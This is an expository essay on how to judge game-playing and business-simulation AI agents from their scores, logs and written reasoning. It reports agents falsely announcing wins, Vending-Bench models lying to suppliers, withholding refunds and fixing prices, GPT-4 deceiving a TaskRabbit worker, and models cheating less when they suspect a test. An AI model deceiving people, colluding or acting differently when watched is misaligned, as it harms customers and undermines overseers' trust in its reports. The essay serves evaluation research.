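Researchers could test these explanations by branching saved games. They would pick perhaps 50 moments in dungeons where the model has a long way to walk and make two copies of each. They would then edit the game's memory so that the party is healthy in one copy and weak in the other. They would also have to rewrite the model's notes so that only the health figures differ between copies, since the old notes would contradict the edited game. Finally, they would remove Dig and Escape Ropes from every copy, so that the model has to find a route whether it goes on or turns back.

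Two further copies, both with healthy parties, would help separate the effect of low health from the effect of the alarmed writing that accompanies it. In one, the researchers would insert urgent passages about healing like those the model wrote in the original run, but about an earlier battle so that they don't misstate the party's current health. In the other, they would insert calm text of the same length about the same battle.

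They would then count the runs in which the model calls the pathfinder within 50 turns. Not calling it might be reasonable, so they would also give every copy the same route problem with a known answer, on a map unrelated to the dungeon.

| Explanation | Weak party compared with healthy party | Alarmed text compared with calm text |
|---|---|---|
| The dungeon is difficult | No difference | No difference |
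| The model was sensibly planning to escape | No difference once escape items are gone | No difference |
| Low health impairs reasoning through the alarmed writing | Worse | Worse |
| Low health impairs reasoning in some other way | Worse | No difference |

If the model called the pathfinder in 60 percent of healthy runs, the researchers would need about 95 independent runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent. Two runs from each of the 50 saved games would give 100, although runs from the same saved game aren't fully independent. A clear result would show that low health makes this model reason worse in this harness, but not that the model feels anything like panic.

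A log is sometimes enough to identify the cause of a behaviour without an experiment, when the behaviour includes a detail with only one plausible source. In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes he wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the originals. Gemini, playing Blue, spent many hours looking for tea. Nothing in the game could have suggested this, so the idea almost certainly came from text about the remakes in Gemini's training data.

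### When agents report their own success

Gemini wrote about the tea, and much of what people know about language-model agents comes from the agents' own writing. That writing can be wrong about even simple facts of an episode. In CausalGame, GPT-OSS-120B described a batch of drones as comfortably above the 75 percent survival it needed, but 49.5 percent of the drones in its final test survived. GLM-4.7 predicted that it would pass the same threshold and got 50.1 percent. MiniMax-M2 expressed confidence that it had found the best design, but that design scored 31.9 percent.

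Chen and colleagues list the 39 sessions with false claims of success under "hacking behaviors", but the quotations don't fully support that label. GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote their statements before they saw the final result, so these were bad forecasts, and nothing in them suggests an attempt to mislead. False claims of success were also uncommon, occurring in about 1.5 percent of the 2,520 planned sessions (30 models playing 14 scenarios three times in each of two modes).

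Other agents have falsely reported winning games that they could see on the screen. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, a post by Adam Binksmith, describes a week in August 2025 when seven agents, each with its own computer, tried to complete as many games as possible. By Binksmith's count, they won none. Claude Opus 4.1 played Mahjong Solitaire by clicking on tiles that didn't match, never removed a pair, and after a while declared victory. Claude Opus 4 announced a win at Minesweeper, claiming to have flagged all ten mines with none left on the counter, but it had flagged four and the counter showed six.

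AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), a page about the same week, repeats the false reports in a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summary names Opus 4.1 as the likely winner, credits it with finishing Mahjong Solitaire, and reports that Opus 4 completed Minesweeper in 108 seconds. It also counts Opus 4.1's game of 2048 as complete, although the agent's best tile was 256, three doublings short. AI Digest warns readers that the summary may contain mistakes, but the only way to find these mistakes was to look at the screen.

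Binksmith found it very hard to tell whether the agents had misread the screen or misrepresented it. He noted that they seemed to imagine success much more often than failure, though this was only an impression. Researchers could test whether an agent had misread a Minesweeper screen by showing the same screen to fresh copies of the model, with no contest to win, and asking them to count the flags. If the fresh copies also counted ten, poor vision would be enough to explain the agent's claim. If they counted four, something about the contest or the agent's earlier messages must have contributed to the claim.

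AI Village staff also searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review of the project's first year. They found 64 cases, about 0.06 percent of the summaries, in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so. This count would miss any agent that fabricated a result without writing that it intended to.

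Tekofsky also points out that the project ran only one copy of each model, with one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept blaming its own misclicks on faulty software, and its notes were full of earlier "bugs". A fresh copy might not have developed the habit. The record is therefore much weaker evidence of what each model tends to do than of what these particular agents did.

### Written reasoning as evidence

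An agent's reasoning before a move seems more trustworthy than its boasts afterwards. Claude's reasoning made one explanation of its trouble with the boulder puzzle more convincing than the other. But a written reason is good evidence of a cause only if the model relied on it. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses reasoning as evidence test whether it is faithful and report the result.

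A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its behaviour. Researchers test for this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Asking the model afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) finds that models don't acknowledge an influence even when it is present in their written reasoning.

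Researchers can test whether an agent's reasoning affects its action by changing the text of the reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with agents that had to work out from a log whether a file was locked before moving it. The researchers made pairs of logs that differed in whether the file ended up locked. Agents using their own reasoning moved the file in 4 of the locked versions and 37 of the unlocked ones. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, they moved the file in 39 of the locked versions, so the action followed the reasoning even when the log contradicted it.

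Such tests need a control. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change what a model did. A test that only deletes the reasoning therefore overstates how much its content matters. When the researchers compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, the content still had a modest effect. The Pokémon experiment needs a copy with calm text for the same reason.

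*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when, during its reasoning, a model decides what to do. A small language model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 maze. The researchers cut off its reasoning at 98,310 points and made it choose a direction at each one. On average, the model's preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning identifiably stated the choice. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before the statement appeared, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

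An agent may therefore make its decision well before the sentence that announces it, and the reasons next to that sentence may be justifications after the fact. But the reasoning did affect the choice. When the researchers transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text.

Okcu and colleagues also give three examples in which the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked. The information was available to the model but didn't determine its move. Someone watching the replay would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model hadn't noticed the wall. Three examples can't show how common this is, and larger models may behave differently.

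Many studies check only whether an agent's actions match the reasoning in its logs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls this match behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence from interventions that the reasoning helped to produce the action. An agent that decides first and then writes a matching justification would be behaviourally faithful but not mechanistically faithful. A good score cannot replace either test, because *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable relationship between a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its reasoning after accounting for differences between models and tasks.

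Researchers can also change how much a model reasons. In the survival game ALEM, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept long, structured notes, which made it look like a natural planner. When Tessera and colleagues lowered its reasoning setting, its average note shrank from 207 characters to 69, and the share of notes with plans for particular turns fell from 12.4 to 0.1 percent. Gemini's planning therefore depended on the reasoning setting. Its coordination score also fell by 7.8 points, but this doesn't show that the missing plans were responsible, because the lower setting also changed the rest of its reasoning. To test whether the plans affected the score, the researchers could keep the reasoning setting fixed and delete the plans from the notes.

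These experiments depend on access to the full reasoning. For many commercial models, outsiders see only a summary, which they can't edit and feed back in.

### Lessons from talking apes

Scientists have made this kind of mistake before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such a pair of signs would turn up by chance.

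The psychologist Herb Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could learn language. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim with the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeated a request for an orange, with little or no grammar. The evidence better fitted the simpler explanation that Nim had learned to get food by making lots of signs.

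Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming. Striking examples circulate without any count of how often they occur, and many studies lack a control condition. In one study of chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, which they accept as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also just have been playing badly.

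They are particularly wary of words for mental states. Saying that an agent deceived someone implies that it gave false information while having accurate information itself. Opus 4's Minesweeper announcement was false, but it would have been deceptive only if the model had registered that six mines were left. The description "Opus 4 reported ten flags when the screen showed four" is just as informative as calling the announcement deceptive, and it makes no claim about the model's mind.

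In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough, a rule known as Morgan's canon. Summerfield and colleagues appeal to a similar principle of parsimony. By this standard, "low health leads the model to write repeatedly about healing" is a better explanation of the behaviour in the Pokémon run than "the model panics".

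The canon is a good rule for choosing words before anyone has run a test, but it can't show that the simpler explanation is true. Sometimes neither explanation is clearly simpler. "Keep going right" and "go to the wall" are about equally simple, and only the passable wall distinguished them. The two readings of why the XLand agent threw objects around before one became a ramp are also about equally simple. Lower abilities are also hard to identify in a language model, for which imitating a person's account of fear may be easier than keeping track of a map.

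### What one case can prove

Anecdotes can be sufficient evidence when the claim is only that something can happen, because a single well-documented case refutes "no agent can do this". Tekofsky describes the AI Village as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment".

In Gemini's Pokémon run, the player had to cross the Cycling Road, where a slope constantly pushes the player south. Because the harness limited how quickly Gemini could press buttons, two squares on the road became traps that a human player could have escaped. Gemini landed on one. It tried walking out, then Dig and an Escape Rope, and after four hours it escaped with Fly, a move that carries the player to a town. Google's researchers argue that the model couldn't have read about this solution, since the trap doesn't exist in the ordinary game. Gemini could well have read what Fly does, but it still had to think of using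 it there. This single case shows that the model could find an unusual way out, but not how often it would do so or whether four hours was fast.

An explanation can only be checked this way if the case is well documented. In a famous story from the testing of GPT-4, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied about being blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and that the full transcript isn't public. Without the transcript, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour was the model's own.

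A single case also proves only the part of the description that the record supports. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. The call proves that players can make false calls, but it doesn't prove that this player cheats, because an honest mistake would look the same. Repeated false calls in the player's own favour would be better evidence of cheating. Likewise, the Minesweeper screen proves that an agent can announce that it has won when it hasn't, but not that it can lie about winning.

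Developers can act early on a possible danger without overstating the evidence. After one suspicious episode, they can close a possible loophole the same day and still describe what they saw as one episode with an unknown cause. Some researchers argue that when a behaviour could be dangerous, it is too risky to wait for controls and counts of how often it occurs. Summerfield and colleagues accept that fast progress sometimes justifies publishing early, but they object to treating weak evidence as strong just because the stakes are high.

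## Reading the score and the behaviour together

After a team has tested its explanation of an agent's behaviour, it still has to decide how much weight to give that explanation relative to the agent's score. Sometimes the two seem to conflict only because the score combines results badly, so it makes sense to improve the score first.

### A better way to combine tasks

In XLand, an episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for each step in which it satisfies its goal. An agent that starts next to the ball it needs can earn almost 900 points, while even an excellent player might earn only 300 if the ball is hidden behind several walls. Adding up raw points would give the easy task about three times as much influence on the total as the hard one.

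Stooke and colleagues therefore used normalised percentiles. They divided the agent's score on each task by a reference score, which reflects how well the strongest agents trained so far do on that task when they play each other. (This reference is the value of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.) An agent that earns 240 points where the reference is 300 has a normalised score of 0.8. The researchers then sorted these scores from worst to best and read off the percentiles. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 10th shows how the agent does on tasks near the bottom of its range.

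Agent A counts as better than agent B only if it dominates B:

P_k(A) ≥ P_k(B) for every percentile k, and P_k(A) > P_k(B) for at least one k

Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, while agent B scores 0.88 on all ten. A has the higher mean, 0.90 to 0.88, but neither agent dominates, because A is ahead at the median (1.0 to 0.88) and B is ahead at the lowest percentile (0.88 to 0). The better choice depends on whether a complete failure on one task in ten is acceptable, and someone who saw only the means would miss this tradeoff.

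This rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked, and a chance difference at a single percentile is enough to break dominance. The reference scores also change as agents improve, so a score of 0.8 in one generation doesn't mean the same as 0.8 in the next unless someone recalculates both with the same reference. Because the percentiles come from sorted scores, they don't show which tasks an agent failed, so an agent that can't hide and one that can't climb could have identical percentiles.

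Even a well-built score only measures results. CivBench's final scores didn't separate its four models, and some ForageWorld agents with similar rewards had learned differently, so researchers had to look at behaviour to tell them apart. Judging agents is harder when one has a clearly better score but its logs show worse behaviour.

### Vending-Bench and its instructions

Andon Labs' simulated business game *Vending-Bench 2* provides a well-documented series of such conflicts. A language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

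The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The leaderboard also offers a geometric mean, which multiplies the n balances and takes the nth root, so one bad run lowers the result much more. An agent with four runs at $15,000 and one at $500 has an ordinary average of $12,100 and a geometric mean of about $7,600. An agent that makes $11,000 every time would rank below it on the ordinary average but well above it on the geometric mean.

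The agent's instructions include the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Radio Royal's coverage of Claude Opus 4.6 quotes an even blunter one, "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card, the prompt for Claude Mythos Preview's arena games threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

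If an agent lies to a supplier under these instructions, that is good evidence that the model will lie when someone tells it that only money counts. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do if its instructions also asked for honest trading. Researchers could test this by adding one sentence that forbids deception, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the lies and the balances. A drop in the balance would also give a rough idea of how much the lies had earned.

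### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of what Opus 4.6 did to get there, which included colluding on prices, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. An unpaid refund of $3.50 changes a balance of $8,017 by about 0.04 percent, so nobody could have found it from the scores.

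In May, Andon Labs reported the opposite in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". The company found none of the lying or power-seeking in Opus 4.8 that it had reported in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals, though less often. It made much less money than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

Judging by the logs, Opus 4.8 earned less mostly because of management mistakes that honesty didn't require. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left the machine mostly empty, and in the arena it kept its price for a can of Coke well above its rivals' after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document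 about 100 times per run.

Andon Labs then reran Opus 4.8 at a lower reasoning setting, and it did better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 had used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and its harness had condensed the conversation more than twice as often to fit the context window. Andon Labs suspects that this condensing made the model lose track of its business. The new runs are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because the lower setting changed how much the model reasoned as well as how much it remembered. Running the model at the maximum setting with a larger context window would separate the two effects.

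The reasons Opus 4.8 gave also raise some doubt about the "better alignment". When it turned down a questionable deal, it usually wrote about the possible consequences, as when it rejected a price-fixing offer as "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written about ethics and integrity in similar situations. In another game, Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if these are, Opus 4.8 might behave worse when it sees no risk of a penalty.

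Opus 5 set a new record on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in the summer, with an average of $11,182. Each model plays this benchmark alone, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents the figure as the result of a year of competitive trading in which the model made up bids from suppliers. Opus 5 could only fix prices with rivals in the arena, so its cartels can't have contributed to that balance. Readers can easily miss this when an article reports the score and the misconduct together.

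TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the arena, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 took a week to tell Kimi K3 that it had abandoned an agreement between them. These counts don't show which model was least likely to keep its word. A model that broke 11 of 60 agreements would be more reliable than one that broke its only agreement, so the number of agreements each model made has to appear beside the number it broke.

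Five days before those results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic's audit and a year-long contest for money put the model in very different situations. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't think it is safe to dismiss the game on the grounds that the model knows it is a simulation. According to TechFeed, he thinks nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real work as reliably as people tell video games from life.

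### September's results

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs by each of three new models and four arena games between them. The balances below come from the solo runs, and the behaviour comes from both the solo runs and the arena games.

| Model | Average balance | What Andon Labs reports from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
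| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |

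How much money a model made in this game doesn't show how it behaved. According to Andon Labs, the model that made the most money never lied, but the one that made the second most did. Opus 5.5 also lied, and it made the least. So an agent can do well at this game without deceiving anyone, and deception doesn't guarantee a good result.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs sensibly counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

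One example shows why a reader needs the model's reasoning as well as its emails. On day 200, Opus 5.5 estimated that its agreed prices with one distributor were about 1.2 times a benchmark, and decided to offer a new supplier about 0.95 times the benchmark. That was about 79 percent of what it had been paying, which is a normal opening offer. But its email said the prices it was offering were roughly what the old distributor had charged it "for months". It had paid more than that, and had dealt with the distributor for only about three weeks.

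In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which would save $350 on 1,000 cans. But we can't attribute all of that saving to the lie, because the supplier might have agreed to $1.00 if the model had simply asked.

Most of the evidence in the September post is quoted incidents like these, with only a few counts. The best count concerns cartels, which Opus 5 joined in all six of its arena games and Opus 5.5 joined in none of its four. If both models were equally inclined to collude, all six cartel games would be Opus 5's by chance only once in 210 times. However, the two models faced different rivals, and a cartel needs a willing partner. Still, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which at least suggests that the idea came up often.

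Andon Labs doesn't report how many of each model's claims about prices were false, which is the most important number for judging lying. The examples prove that all three new models lied, but not which lied most. Six solo runs without a lie wouldn't prove much about Astra either, because a model that lied in 39 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing six such runs.

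Quoted incidents are even weaker evidence for claims about motives. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models want to misbehave when their training rewards it, but don't want to think of themselves as bad, so they rationalise what they do. A log can contain an excuse next to a bad decision, but it would take an experiment to show that the model needed the excuse to make that decision.

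### A low score and a suspicious player

In November, Claude Fable 5.2, which had led the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with $16,484. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of a post by Andon Labs, Fable 5.2 recognised that it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake.

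It also traded timidly. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40 percent more than it needed to. If a drink sells for $3 and should cost $1.50, paying 40 percent more cuts the profit on each one from $1.50 to 90 cents.

Suspicion may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. Andon Labs said that caution was only part of the cause, and 新智元 also mentions trouble with memory. Suppliers in this game cheat and go bankrupt, so a model that believed everything was real would also have had reason to start small.

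The rank makes the result look worse than the balance does. Fable 5.2 made about 78 percent more than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422. Its balance would have ranked fourth on the leaderboard before GPT-6 Sol and several others were added. Even the leader is far below the estimate of about $63,000 that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives for a strong human strategy.

An experiment on a different kind of task provides better evidence that suspicion can change what this model does than the vending logs do on their own. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a test environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while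 Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and changed one line in one environment, and peralice called the results very tentative.

Models that recognise a test don't always become more cautious or better behaved, and two models can respond in opposite ways. A slide from Petersson's talk at AI Engineer (2026) quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8, by contrast, sometimes considered what punishments the game's designers might have programmed.

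cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out alongside Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, a judge model using readings from inside the network concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. A count of suspicious runs doesn't tell a reader whether to adjust the model's results up or down.

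Researchers could disguise Vending-Bench by renaming the company and products and changing the numbers behind customer demand, then compare several runs of this version with the original. If Fable 5.2 placed bigger orders and made more money in the disguised version, suspicion had probably been holding it back. Its balance might instead fall, since remembering how the original game calculates demand could have been an advantage. The researchers would also need to run other models in both versions, in case the new numbers made the game easier.

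### When the game is at fault

A program that generates thousands of tasks will sometimes generate an impossible one, for example by putting the only purple ball on a ledge that no player can reach. DeepMind reported that its XLand agent earned some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for a person, so Stooke and colleagues limit their claim to "humanly solvable" levels.

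That claim is narrower than it sounds, because an agent can earn some reward by satisfying the goal for one step out of 900. The claim also can't cover the hand-written probe tasks, since the agent failed one of them and later learned it with a little extra training.

Impossible tasks usually distort agents' scores more than their ranking. If five tasks out of 100 are impossible, an agent that completes 76 scores 76 percent overall but 80 percent (76 / 95) on the possible tasks. An agent that completes 57 goes from 57 to 60 percent. The first agent leads either way, but a developer might waste weeks trying to train an agent to complete the impossible tasks.

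A task is possible if any player has completed it, so only the tasks that everyone fails need checking. Those failures don't prove that a task is impossible, but a person can try it, or a programmer can write a script that plays the intended solution. The checker shouldn't know which agent the team hopes will do well, because people may be tempted to call a task broken when their favourite fails it.

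In AI-generated games, it is often hard to tell whether the agent or the game caused a failure, because the agent may get stuck on a bug that no person has ever seen. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* reports an audit of 50 game-playing trajectories, of which the auditors judged 46 sound (92 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 81 to 97 percent). Nearly one trajectory in five could therefore be unsound, and a team that blamed every failure in such a set on the agent, or every failure on the game, would make a fair number of mistakes.

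It is sometimes hard to separate the agent from the game. For example, Opus 4.8 wrote far more than it needed to, and the harness then condensed its conversation. Changing either the model or the harness could fix that.

### Explore some runs, then count on others

Reading logs is a good way to find behaviour that nobody expected, but a poor way to measure how common it is, because the runs that suggested an idea will tend to support it. Suppose a researcher compares two identical agents on 20 kinds of behaviour, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

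The remedy is to keep some runs unread. Andon Labs went only part of the way with Opus 4.8. It made new runs because the first result was surprising, but it offered its explanation after seeing how they turned out, and checked it by counting reasoning tokens and how often the conversation was condensed. Testing the explanation independently would have taken another set of runs. A full procedure for Vending-Bench might use 40 runs per model and go like this:

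1. Before anyone opens a log, set aside 30 of the 40 runs at random. Read the other ten freely, including the strangest ones.
2. Choose a small number of behaviours to measure, and write a code for each. For lies to suppliers, Andon Labs' definition is a good start. The code also has to settle whether a vague claim such as "others charge less" counts, and what to divide by.
3. Test the codes on some of the ten runs with a second labeller or a model judge, and revise them until the agreement is good enough.
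4. Write down the final codes, the main comparison and the rule for excluding broken runs, with the date.
5. Label the 30 unread runs without knowing the model's name or its final balance, as far as the logs allow.
6. Publish the rates with their intervals next to the score, along with the passages behind the labels.

If the model judge labels the runs, a person still has to check a sample of the runs that no one has read, so that the team can correct for the judge's mistakes. The unit of analysis should be the run rather than the email, because an agent that settles on a false price early may repeat it in 50 emails.

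The result could look like this, with invented figures for two agents:

| Agent | Average balance | Runs with at least one lie to a supplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | 12 of 30 | 25–58% |
| B | $11,000 | 3 of 30 | 3–26% |

The two intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 49 percentage points, so A does seem to lie in more runs. The balances need intervals too. A reader can then see that A made somewhat more money and lied more often, without having to accept a formula for weighing one against the other.

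If a striking new behaviour turns up in the 30 runs, the team should still report it as an exploratory finding. The team then needs fresh runs to estimate how common the behaviour is.

Andon Labs puts the price of a simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Thirty confirmation runs would therefore cost about $3,100 for GPT-6 Sol and $24,300 for GPT-6 Astra. A team that can't afford this can follow the same steps in the same order with fewer runs and accept wider intervals.

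### Ranking, diagnosis and release

A ranking should follow the score if every agent played under the same conditions and the gap is larger than the noise. Andon Labs lists Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. Whether those margins are standard deviations or standard errors, a difference of $245 is too small to show which model is better at the game. GPT-6 Sol's lead of more than $5,000 over Opus 5.5 is much more convincing.

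The lies in GPT-6 Sol's logs don't change that ranking, because the rules awarded points only for money. If the organisers want to rank honest traders, they should add honesty to the rules and rerun all the agents. Taking points off afterwards for whatever misconduct a reader noticed would penalise the agents whose logs received the most attention. If an agent's balance came from a bug, however, the organisers should fix the bug and rerun all the agents, or at least apply the same exclusion to all of them.

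A developer who wants to know what to fix has to read the logs. Opus 4.8's low balance didn't show whether the model needed better judgement about suppliers, a shorter reasoning process or more memory, and each of these needs a different fix. The developer should use the logs to identify the most likely cause, change only that, and then use the score to check whether the change helped.

Release decisions need yet another standard, because the average matters less than the worst thing an agent is reasonably likely to do. One well-documented incident can be enough to delay a release or restrict what the agent may do while the developer investigates, even if such incidents are rare. A high balance shouldn't offset the incident, because the people who would lose from a false refund promise don't share in the profit.

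Showing that an agent rarely deceives customers takes much more evidence than showing that it sometimes does. To be 95 percent confident that an agent deceives customers in fewer than 1 percent of runs, a developer would need 299 independent runs with no deception. At Opus 5.5's price, those runs would cost over $142,000. Probe tasks that put the agent straight into a refund dispute would cost far less. The developer would also have to vary how obvious the test is, because one line in the prompt changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much. All of these results come from simulations, so they justify limiting and monitoring an agent in a real shop more than they predict what it would do there.

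### Can researchers just pick their story?

A sceptic could object that a year-long log contains evidence for almost any account of a model's behaviour. Researchers' opinion of the model will affect whether they notice its lies or its scruples, whereas its score is the same for every reader.

Impressions of a model's behaviour can be unreliable. peralice's post was originally called "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but a reader's comment made peralice unsure that this was true, and peralice changed the title. The cheating rates of 34 and 7 percent stayed the same. peralice had also skimmed runs from another set of tests that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, and at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's own account sounded so honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code,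 and that the difference was material.

But both mistakes could be corrected because the evidence was specific. It included rates that didn't depend on the title and code that could be compared with the model's claims. Andon Labs' posts also include findings that don't fit a simple story about ruthless machines, such as Opus 4.8's lack of lies and GPT-6 Astra's clean record. That is somewhat reassuring, but readers still have to trust the company's choice of examples. If it published complete logs, or at least a random sample of them, critics could look for examples it left out.

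Scoring also requires researchers to choose the harness, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and whether to use an ordinary or a geometric mean, and any of these choices can change which agent comes first. For both scores and judgements of behaviour, researchers can guard against bias by making their choices before they see the results they will report.

Choosing the codes still requires judgement. One researcher might count a price cartel in a game as misconduct, while another might see it as good play under instructions that mention only money. Fixing the code in advance can't resolve that disagreement, but it means both researchers can accept the same count of cartels and argue about whether cartels in a game matter.
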